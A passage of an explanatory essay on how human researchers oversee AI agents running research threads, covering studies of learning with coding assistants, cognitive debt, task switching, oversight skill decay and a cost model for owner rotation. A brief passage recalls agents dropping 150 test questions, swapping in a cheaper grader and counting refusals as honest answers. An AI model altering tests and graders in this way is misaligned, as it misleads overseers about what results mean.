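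The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people without AI had more practice doing this. The median person without AI made three errors, compared with one for the median person with AI. People could fix some of those errors only by learning how Trio works.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI by how they used it.

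| How people used the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it take over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
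| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who wrote their own code scored about as well as the group without AI, but the owner of an agent-run thread can't work that way. The five people in the last two rows are more relevant because they let AI write code and still learned. They took four or five minutes longer than those who delegated everything.

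Five people are too few to prove much. They also chose their own approach, so someone curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have scored well anyway. The trial measured how well people learned a new tool in an hour, whereas an owner usually already knows the field and has to understand a particular piece of work over months.

### When an agent edits the files

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chatbot did, because people are even less involved in the work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a web version of noughts and crosses with a larger board and new rules. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic code snippets, so they had to write or adapt most of the program themselves.

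Each student then answered 12 questions about their own program and spent up to 20 minutes adding features such as a reset button. Everyone had only the chatbot for this second task.

The students with the agent built better first versions in less time but understood them much less well. They did only slightly better at adding features, and did worse once Balepur and colleagues controlled for the quality of the first version. They seem to have started from better code but found it harder to work with.

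Among students who used the agent, novices' first versions were as accurate as those of more skilled students, but the novices understood their own versions less well. A laboratory therefore can't infer from a thread's good results that its owner understands it.

Students who reviewed the agent's changes more carefully understood the work better. The seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the six who let some changes through by typing their next request answered 62%. The careful reviewers had also scored higher on a web programming test beforehand, so the reviewing may explain only part of the difference. They still scored lower than the average student who had used the chatbot.

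More encouragingly for owners, the students with the agent did not do worse on questions that showed them a piece of code and asked what would happen if it changed. They did worse on the other three types of question, which asked what was in their code or what a part of it was for. The difference matters because an owner can look up the name of a function, but has to be able to predict what a change to an experiment will do. Still, the program was small, and the students had no reason to expect questions about it. An owner who knows that a handover is coming might read more carefully.

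### Asking the agents to explain

Agents can also help owners understand code. At Anthropic, 42% of the staff surveyed used Claude every day to explain existing code, while 37% used it daily to write new features. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), an earlier experiment with novices from after-school coding clubs, found that those who had used an AI code generator did no worse than those who had not when they later had to change code by hand or work without it. An owner can now ask an agent about an old script that would once have taken a day to work out, and use the time for something harder.

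But the value of an explanation seems to depend on what people do with it. The two people in the Trio trial who asked about code they had just received scored 86%. In the website experiment, the six students who asked the agent to explain their code averaged 64%, slightly below those who had pasted in the instructions. Both groups are tiny. The difference may arise because asking an agent to "explain the whole project" produces a long answer that is easy to skim, while someone who asks a specific question has already noticed a gap in their understanding.

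An explanation can also be wrong. Suppose the agents tell Ana that a method fails on coding tasks because it relies on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are poor on code. This sounds convincing, and she could repeat it to Ben without knowing whether it is true. If it is, the method should work better on the coding tasks where those guesses are good. Ana can write down how large a difference she expects and have the agents test it. If she can't think of a prediction, she probably hasn't understood the explanation.

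### Cognitive debt

An owner's understanding matters to colleagues as well. In *Cognitive debt*, Margaret-Anne Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, describes a course she taught in which student teams built software products. By the seventh or eighth week, one team could no longer make even simple changes without breaking something. Storey recalls that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to work together, which was a bigger problem than the messy code the students blamed.

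Cognitive debt is a team's gradual loss of shared understanding of its own system. It differs from technical debt, which is hurried code that is hard to change later. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, adds "intent debt", which builds up when people don't record their goals and reasons. Good handover notes reduce intent debt, but they reduce cognitive debt only if somebody reads and understands them.

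A permanent owner doesn't necessarily protect a laboratory from cognitive debt. According to LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt*, Storey also counts it as cognitive debt when understanding is concentrated in one person, so a thread that only its owner understands is already in debt. Rotation would reveal the problem before the owner leaves, since one of Storey's warning signs is that newcomers take a long time to get up to speed and their colleagues struggle to help them.

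An owner who doesn't understand the agents' work may be the last to notice. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", in which people accept an AI's output with little scrutiny. Their confidence rose even when the AI was wrong. So an owner who claims to understand a thread may only have found the agents' reports easy to read.

Some readers objected that cognitive debt is just poor engineering, and that clear specifications, thorough reviews and good tests would prevent it. Storey (2026), in *Cognitive debt revisited*, agrees in principle, but thinks AI has made code so easy to produce that even disciplined teams will have to hold back deliberately to keep up with it. Her evidence is mainly the student team and reports from other developers, and she herself asks how anyone could measure the debt.

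Storey suggests that at least one person should fully understand each change an AI makes before it ships. With agents working hundreds of hours a week, no owner could fully understand every change to a research thread. An owner could do so for changes to the test, the grader and the data, which determine what the results mean. In the earlier example, this would have covered the 150 dropped questions, the cheaper grader and the decision to count refusals as honest answers.

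She also recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write, and warns against letting AI write all the documentation, because a team can then appear to understand a system that nobody has studied. Owners of agent-run threads didn't write their code either. A monthly walkthrough for the deputy would show how well the owner can explain it, without a change of owner.

### Switching threads and changing owners

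On a typical day, Ana may switch between several threads as their agents finish experiments. This disrupts her concentration, but she can recover most of it within minutes. When she gives up a thread at the end of a quarter, her successor needs days or weeks to learn what she already knew. Solving one of these problems would not necessarily solve the other.

The difficulty during the day comes partly from what Sophie Leroy, a professor of business, calls attention residue. When people switch tasks, part of their attention stays on the previous one. *The surprising benefits of time pressure at work* (Jarrett, 2009) describes two experiments on this from Leroy's *Why is it so hard to do my work?* (2009). In the first, 84 students worked on a word puzzle, then quickly decided whether strings of letters were real words, and then assessed job applicants. Some had a puzzle that was impossible to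 finish, and half were under time pressure. Students who were especially fast at recognising words from the puzzle were probably still thinking about it.

Those who finished the puzzle under time pressure showed the fewest signs of this. In the second experiment, with 78 students, they also assessed the applicants better than students who hadn't finished or who had finished without time pressure. Leroy's explanation is that a deadline helps people feel that a task is really over.

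A research thread is rarely finished when its owner switches to another. As a remedy, Leroy and her colleague Glomb suggest taking a minute before switching to note where you stopped and what to do next, according to the University of Washington. An owner could do this several times a day. The experiments each lasted a single session, so it is unknown whether residue also follows people from one quarter to the next. Ana might well keep thinking about thread 1 during her first days on another, especially if she were still waiting for an important result.

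Software developers seem to cope with a fair amount of switching. In *The Sky Is Not the Limit* (2016), Vasilescu, Blincoe and colleagues examined the work of 1,255 prolific GitHub developers. The developers' output didn't fall as long as they worked on no more than four projects a week. Those with many projects produced more if they concentrated on a few each day.

This doesn't mean an owner can safely supervise four threads. Vasilescu and colleagues measured how much developers produced, so they wouldn't have noticed anyone who produced the same amount but understood less of it. They also chose people with at least 500 contributions over five years, who may be unusually good at working on several projects at once.

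Kohl, Vasilescu and Prikladnicki (2020) repeated the study at a software company in *Multitasking Across Industry Projects* and concluded that interruptions of less than three minutes did no harm. Longer interruptions were harmful, and returning to the original task was harder the more the context had changed. An owner could therefore restart a failed run on another thread with little disruption, but stopping to judge whether a surprising score is real would disrupt their work more.

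There is no reliable formula for the overhead that each extra project adds. Tregubov and colleagues found in 2017 that developers who were interrupted more often were less productive. But Never Work in Theory's *Impact of task switching and work interruptions* (2021) notes that their data didn't support a well-known rule of thumb that each additional project adds a fixed amount.

The time lost in switching between threads can add up. If Ana switches six times a day and needs 15 minutes each time to remember where she was, she loses an hour and a half a day, or about ten working days in a 55-day quarter. In the rota for six researchers, each person spent seven days a quarter on handovers. The 15 minutes is a guess, but a laboratory that worries about the time rotation takes should also count how many threads each owner has.

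### Fewer threads or longer terms

The number of threads also determines how closely an owner can follow each one. Suppose Ana has 30 hours a week to study the agents' work, and the agents on each thread run for a combined 300 hours a week.

| Threads she owns | Term | Her hours per thread each week | Her hours per thread by the end | Agent-hours for each of her hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 11 weeks | 7.5 | 82.5 | 40 |
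| Four | 44 weeks | 7.5 | 330 | 40 |
| One | 11 weeks | 30 | 330 | 10 |
| One | 44 weeks | 30 | 1,320 | 10 |

If Ana owns four threads for 44 weeks, she spends as much time on each as she would on a single thread in 11 weeks. But the agents do four times as much work on each thread in 44 weeks as in 11, so she examines it only a quarter as closely. The last column doesn't depend on the length of her term, because the agents keep producing new work for as long as she stays.

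A longer term still helps an owner in other ways. What she learns in March makes the reports in June easier to judge, and she can remember why a hypothesis was dropped. But this works only if she learned enough in March, and an owner who has been spending one hour skimming 40 hours of agents' work may have very little to build on.

Agent-hours are a crude measure, since an agent that waits six hours for a model to train creates nothing to read. The main difficulty with giving each researcher one thread is that six researchers could then run only six threads, rather than the 24 they can run with four each. A laboratory that wants to keep all 24 could instead run fewer agents on each. With four threads and 75 agent-hours a week on each, Ana would again have ten agent-hours to cover in each hour of her own, though she would still lose time switching between threads.

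### When a human check catches errors

An owner with enough time may still approve bad work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents weakens the skills it requires. People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and people who rarely do a task themselves become worse at judging it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better a machine works, the less practice its operator gets at handling failures.

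Replacing owners regularly doesn't help if the new owner is just as out of practice, as Ben would be if he took over thread 1 after three months of supervising agents on thread 2. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a different kind of rotation, in which people move between tasks, or do the same task sometimes with AI and sometimes without. A researcher might spend two weeks between terms running experiments by hand. The laboratory would have to make sure this happened, because in one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a quarter of the people explicitly warned not to use AI used it anyway.

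Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and haven't tested their remedies together. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that its user is expected to authorise. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how much a researcher's judgement declines in a year, or whether it declines at all in someone who reads the work carefully.

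Checks work best when the owner can compare the agents' claim with something the agents don't control. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of formal mathematics, where a computer program checks every step of a proof. The owner can know that the proof is valid without following it, but still has to make sure that it proves the right statement. Few research threads have a check this good, but test questions that the agents have never seen can partly substitute for one.

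The owner also needs the materials to check the agents' work. Of the 24 research systems in the survey, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or run records needed to reproduce a result. The same share reported any method for checking whether a finding was new. A laboratory can keep the code, seeds and run records for its own threads, so that an owner who doubts a score can have it reproduced without relying on the agents' account.

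Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include having owners record their own view before they see the agents' recommendation, which would otherwise influence them. Another is to have work checked by someone who doesn't benefit if it passes. An owner can't fully meet that condition, because a good result makes the owner look good too. This is a reason to have a second reader for important results, however long the owner has been in place.

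A laboratory can also measure how well its owners check by planting errors in the agents' reports. Suppose it plants 20 over a quarter, and Ana catches 14 of them, or 70%. In the same period, she finds ten real errors. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones:

real errors in the reports = 10 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 14

So she has probably missed about four. The estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 48% and 85%, which would mean she missed between two and eleven. It also doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

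The same test could show whether owners get better or worse at checking over their terms, and whether those with one thread catch more planted errors than those with four. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could later use the scores to judge performance. Owners might then spend their time hunting for planted errors instead of thinking about the research. The laboratory would also have to keep the planted errors out of the agents' shared notes and correct each report before anyone built on it.

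## How long a term should last

If an owner needs two months to learn a thread, a two-month term leaves little time to use that knowledge. But an owner who stays for years may stop noticing the thread's faults. Nobody seems to have measured the best term length for AI-run research. A small model can show what the best length depends on, though its inputs are all assumptions chosen for illustration.

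### A model of a 52-week thread

Suppose a thread runs for 52 weeks and each owner serves a term of T weeks, so that it has k = 52/T owners. An owner's understanding after t weeks is:

u(t) = 1 − exp(−t/r)

It starts at 0 and approaches 1, which stands for complete understanding, and r sets the pace. With r = 3, an owner understands 63% of the thread after three weeks, 86% after six and 95% after nine. The cost of a term length, in weeks of a researcher's time, is then:

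cost = h(k − 1) + L(r/T)(1 − exp(−T/r)) + D[c + (1 − c)(1 − p × u(T))ᵏ]

The first part is the cost of handovers. There are k − 1 of them, and each takes h weeks.

The second part is the loss from shallow understanding. L is the loss that bad decisions would cause over the year if the owner understood nothing. The model multiplies L by the average share of the thread that the owner doesn't understand during a term. That share is large in the first weeks and small later, so longer terms have a lower average.

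The last part is the time lost to a serious flaw that is in the thread from the start. The flaw wastes D weeks if nobody finds it within the year, and the square brackets contain the chance of that. The calculation is the same as the earlier fresh-eyes one, except that an owner's chance of noticing an ordinary flaw now depends on how much of the thread they understand. It is p for an owner who understands all of it and half of p for an owner who understands half. The chance that the flaw is a shared blind spot, which no owner will ever see, is c.

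For terms of 13 weeks, with r = 3, h = 1, L = 20, D = 30, p = 0.4 and c = 0, the calculation is:

handovers = 1 × (4 − 1) = 3

shallow understanding = 20 × (3/13) × (1 − exp(−13/3)) = 20 × 0.2277 = 4.55

surviving flaw = 30 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.9869)⁴ = 30 × 0.1342 = 4.03

total = 3 + 4.55 + 4.03 = 11.58

The table gives the total for four term lengths. Each row changes only the inputs it names.

| Assumptions | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
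|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flaw (D = 10) | 23.2 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Costly flaw (D = 30) | 23.4 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Costly flaw, 50% chance of a shared blind spot (c = 0.5) | 38.2 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 25.2 |
| Costly flaw, slow learning (r = 8) | 31.0 | 19.3 | 18.3 | 21.1 |

Short terms are worthwhile when a missed flaw would waste a lot of time, because each new owner may find it. Of the four lengths, a full-year term loses the least time overall if a missed flaw would waste less than about nine weeks of a researcher's time. Half-year terms are best between about nine and 19 weeks, and quarterly terms are best from there up to about 125 weeks, or well over two years. Four-week terms are best only above that.

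Shared blind spots make the best term longer. With c = 0.5, the flaw adds 15 weeks to the expected time lost whatever the laboratory does, and the term affects only the other half of the risk. The best term is therefore the same as it would be for a flaw that wastes 15 weeks when there are no shared blind spots.

Longer terms are also better when owners learn slowly. With r = 8, owners on 13-week terms understand only 80% of the thread on the day they leave, and the thread loses 9.9 weeks to shallow understanding instead of 4.6. This row may be the most realistic for AI-run research if owners who read agents' reports learn more slowly than people who do the work themselves.

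The exact length matters less than avoiding very short terms. In the second row, the total is 12.0 weeks with three owners and 12.2 with five, hardly more than the 11.6 with four. In the last two rows, the totals for 13-week and 26-week terms differ by about a week, far less than the uncertainty in the inputs.

### What the model leaves out

The model gives every owner one chance to find the flaw, however long the term, so it understates the chance that an owner who stays will find it. In the earlier fresh-eyes table, such owners have a further 10% chance in each later quarter. Using that assumption here lowers the 26-week figure in the second row from 14.1 to 12.1 and the 52-week figure from 19.2 to 14.3. Quarterly terms still have the lowest figure, but only just. If the chance in each later quarter were above about 17%, the figure would be lower with one owner all year than with four.

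It also leaves out false alarms, which could change which term length is best. Suppose each new owner has a 10% chance of dropping a sound hypothesis, and losing it sets the work back 30 weeks. That adds 8.1 weeks to the expected time lost with quarterly terms, 3.0 with half-year terms and nothing with a single owner. The totals become 19.7 weeks for quarterly terms, 17.1 for half-year terms and 19.2 for a single owner, so half-year terms are now best and quarterly terms are slightly worse than never changing the owner.

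Finding the flaw in week 51 counts as much as finding it in week 5, although by then other teams may have built on the result. Real flaws can also enter at any time. If the agents introduce one in week 45, only the last owner will have a chance to find it, even if the thread has had four owners.

Shorter terms mean more handovers, which might make reports more honest, as with the Argentine loan officers, but might also lead to more careless choices late in a term, as with the Indian ones. If experiments take four weeks, the careless period could cover 31% of a quarterly term but only 8% of a year-long one.

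Faster agents fit more decisions into each week. If this doubles the number of decisions an ill-informed owner gets wrong, L rises to 40, and the losses in the second row become 16.1 for quarterly terms and 16.4 for half-year terms, which is almost a tie. If twice as much work also depends on the flaw, D doubles to 60, the losses become 20.2 and 27.2, and quarterly terms are clearly better again. A laboratory would have to know which of its losses rise with the agents' speed before changing the length of its terms.

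### Terms that end on a fixed date

Large physics experiments have for years rotated the people in charge of their research. *The CMS Constitution* (CMS Collaboration, 2015), which governs the CMS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, normally gives each physics group two conveners, who coordinate its work and have "primary responsibility" for its results. They serve two-year terms that start a year apart, so each new convener joins one with a year's experience.

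These terms are still in use. The Belgian institute IIHE reports that four of its members will hold CMS coordinating posts from September 2026 to August 2028. Conveners of smaller subgroups at ATLAS, another experiment at the same collider, also serve two years, according to IFAE's *Nazlim Agaras and Imma Riu appointed as conveners of ATLAS physics subgroups* (2022).

Conveners are probably the closest thing in ordinary science to rotating thread owners. But their two-year terms are long compared with a research thread that agents run for a few months, and a convener coordinates many physicists who understand their own analyses. The staggered start is easier to copy. In the rota for six researchers, each owner first spends a quarter as deputy, which provides a similar head start.

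In the model, that head start takes more time than it saves. Half a day a week as deputy adds up to 5.2 weeks over the year, while even a deputy who learned everything before taking over would save at most the 4.6 weeks lost to shallow understanding with quarterly terms. With these inputs, a deputy is worth the time only if they also help in other ways, such as by finding errors or standing in when the owner leaves.

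The model also assumes that a suitable successor is always available. In July 2026, the leaders of physics analysis at ePIC, a collaboration preparing a detector for a future electron–ion collider, had to replace one coordinator and five of their ten conveners. *New PAW Conveners and a PA Coordinator* (Montgomery, Fazio and Reed, 2026) describes this as "far from an easy task", partly because of the "thin workforce, frequent rotations". Candidates needed relevant experience, enough time and a job contract that would outlast the term. One nominee had already convened the same group from 2022 to 2025. A laboratory with six researchers could run short of people new to a thread even sooner.

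Auditing is an example of how a term can allow for learning. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor, says in Treasury & Risk's *A new spin for audit* (2011) that a new partner takes two to three years to get up to speed, which is about half of the five-year term for lead partners in the United States. In the model with r = 3, an owner needs seven weeks to reach 90% understanding, also about half of a 13-week term. With r = 8, it takes 18 weeks, so a term in the same proportion would last about 37 weeks. This is only a rough guide, since Hatfield's "up to speed" may mean more or less than 90%.

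The SEC, which regulates American financial markets, also lets partners learn about a client before their term as lead begins. Its rules allow other senior audit partners to stay with a client for seven years, so someone can spend two years learning about the client and then lead the audit for the full five. The SEC described the limits as a balance between a fresh look and continuity, and did not base them on measurements of which length works best. It had first proposed five-year limits for far more partners, but one commenter pointed out that a single multinational client would have to replace 181 partners in 88 countries.

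*Effects of 2- vs 4-week attending physician inpatient rotations* (2012) reports a randomised trial of term length in which 62 senior doctors at an American teaching hospital served both two-week and four-week turns on the wards. Within 30 days of going home, 21.2% of patients from the two-week turns came back unexpectedly, compared with 21.5% from the four-week turns. High burnout scores were less common after the shorter turns, at 16% compared with 35%. But after two-week turns, 41% of junior doctors gave their supervisor less than a perfect rating for evaluating trainees, compared with 28% after four-week turns.

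Like the owner of an AI-run thread, the senior doctors supervised others who did much of the daily work. Short turns apparently left them less able to judge those people, without making patients' results worse. An owner on a short term might likewise know less about which agents' reports to trust. However, patients stayed less than three days on average, so most went home before their doctor's turn ended, while a year-long thread would not be protected from handovers in this way.

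Levy, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Association of 1‐ versus 2‐week faculty rotations for resident teaching services*, compared even shorter turns at another American hospital. The median patient stay was 94 hours under doctors on one-week turns and 95 hours under those on two-week turns. Burnout was also similar. The junior doctors typically stayed for four weeks, and Levy and colleagues suggest that this may have provided continuity. Agents that stay on a thread might also provide it.

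The study was not randomised, and most doctors who had a preference got the length they wanted. Deaths within 30 days of admission were 4.3% in the one-week group and 2.6% in the two-week group. That difference could be due to chance, but the study, with 1,351 hospital stays, was too small to rule out a real one. Two thirds of the junior doctors who answered a survey preferred two-week turns.

### Terms that end at a milestone

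A term that ends on a fixed date can stop in the middle of an experiment. If it ends at a milestone instead, such as the completion of a set of tests, one person is responsible for both the decision and its result.

Under the U.S. Code's *Career development*, the manager of a major weapons programme must stay at least until the major milestone closest to four years in the job. If one milestone falls after three years and two months and the next after four years and six months, the manager stays for the second. The armed services must set the milestones at the start of the programme, as "clearly definable and measurable events". Where practicable, the successor should arrive before the manager leaves. The law also calls for a policy of encouraging managers to move on eventually, partly to bring in new ideas.

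In practice, managers have often left much earlier. Government Executive's *Defense acquisition chief requires program managers to sign tenure agreements* (2008) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that managers stayed about 17 months on average across 39 major programmes. The auditors warned that frequent changes made it hard to hold one manager accountable for a programme's original plan.

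Arena, Blickstein and colleagues (2013), in *Management Perspectives Pertaining to Root Cause Analyses of Nunn-McCurdy Breaches, Volume 4*, later found that managers who had finished their terms had served an average of 33 months. Too many others were still in the job to tell whether terms had really become longer. The Department of War, now responsible for these programmes, admits in its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* that in many cases it has not followed its own tenure policies, and it again plans to keep managers in place for longer. According to *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base*, a new memorandum calls for terms of at least four years, aligned with delivery cycles.

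A milestone rule does little if the organisation keeps moving people for other reasons, so it would do little in a laboratory that pulls owners off their threads whenever something urgent comes up.

The choice of milestone matters too. If Ana's term ended when the agents' score passed 0.90, she could leave with an apparent success on the day they reached 0.97, and leave Ben to deal with the disappointing tests. "Results on new data, whatever they are" would be better, because she couldn't reach it sooner by accepting a doubtful score.

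A struggling thread may never reach a milestone, so its owner would stay longest where a second opinion might help most. CMS combines time and milestone limits for its detector upgrade coordinator, who serves renewable two-year terms, up to three terms or until the team delivers the technical design reports. A laboratory could similarly end a term at the milestone closest to week 13, but no later than week 20.

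### Terms that end after a number of decisions

Weeks are a poor measure of experience if the agents' pace varies. An owner who waits a month for a large training run may make three major decisions, while another makes 30 in the same time. A laboratory could instead end the term after, say, 52 major decisions, such as changing a test, dropping a hypothesis or approving an expensive experiment.

Research on hiring offers some theoretical support for this. *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization* (Lee, Chao and Duenyas, 2026) models a firm that must fill a fixed number of temporary jobs from a pool of workers. The firm doesn't know how productive each worker is until it has seen them work. Replacing a worker costs money, and the replacement may not be able to start for several periods.

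A timetable fixed in advance can go wrong. If a firm plans to review its workers after ten days and one of them arrives on day eight, it will have hardly any evidence about that person. Under Lee and colleagues' method, the firm therefore waits until it has enough observations, and replaces people less often as its evidence grows. Lee and colleagues prove that the profit lost under this method grows over time about as slowly as under any other, and the method did better than the alternatives in their simulations.

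The comparison with research owners is imperfect. The firm replaces workers to find the most productive ones, and it can measure what they produce. A laboratory that rotates owners replaces even good ones, in the hope that somebody else will notice what they missed. Lee and colleagues also don't model the time workers need to learn the job, which is the main objection to short terms in research.

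Measuring terms in decisions can make that problem worse. At four major decisions a week, a 52-decision term lasts 13 weeks. If faster agents raise the pace to 12 a week, the term shrinks to a little over four weeks, but the owner doesn't necessarily learn any faster. Owners would then leave understanding about three quarters of the thread if r = 3, and about two fifths if r = 8.

Owners could also change the length of their terms by splitting one decision into three or approving several at once. Somebody else would have to count the decisions, using a definition the laboratory wrote beforehand. A simpler option is to use the count as a warning. If an owner reaches 52 decisions in week 5, the laboratory could ask a colleague from another thread to examine the most important ones, and leave the owner in place until the next milestone.
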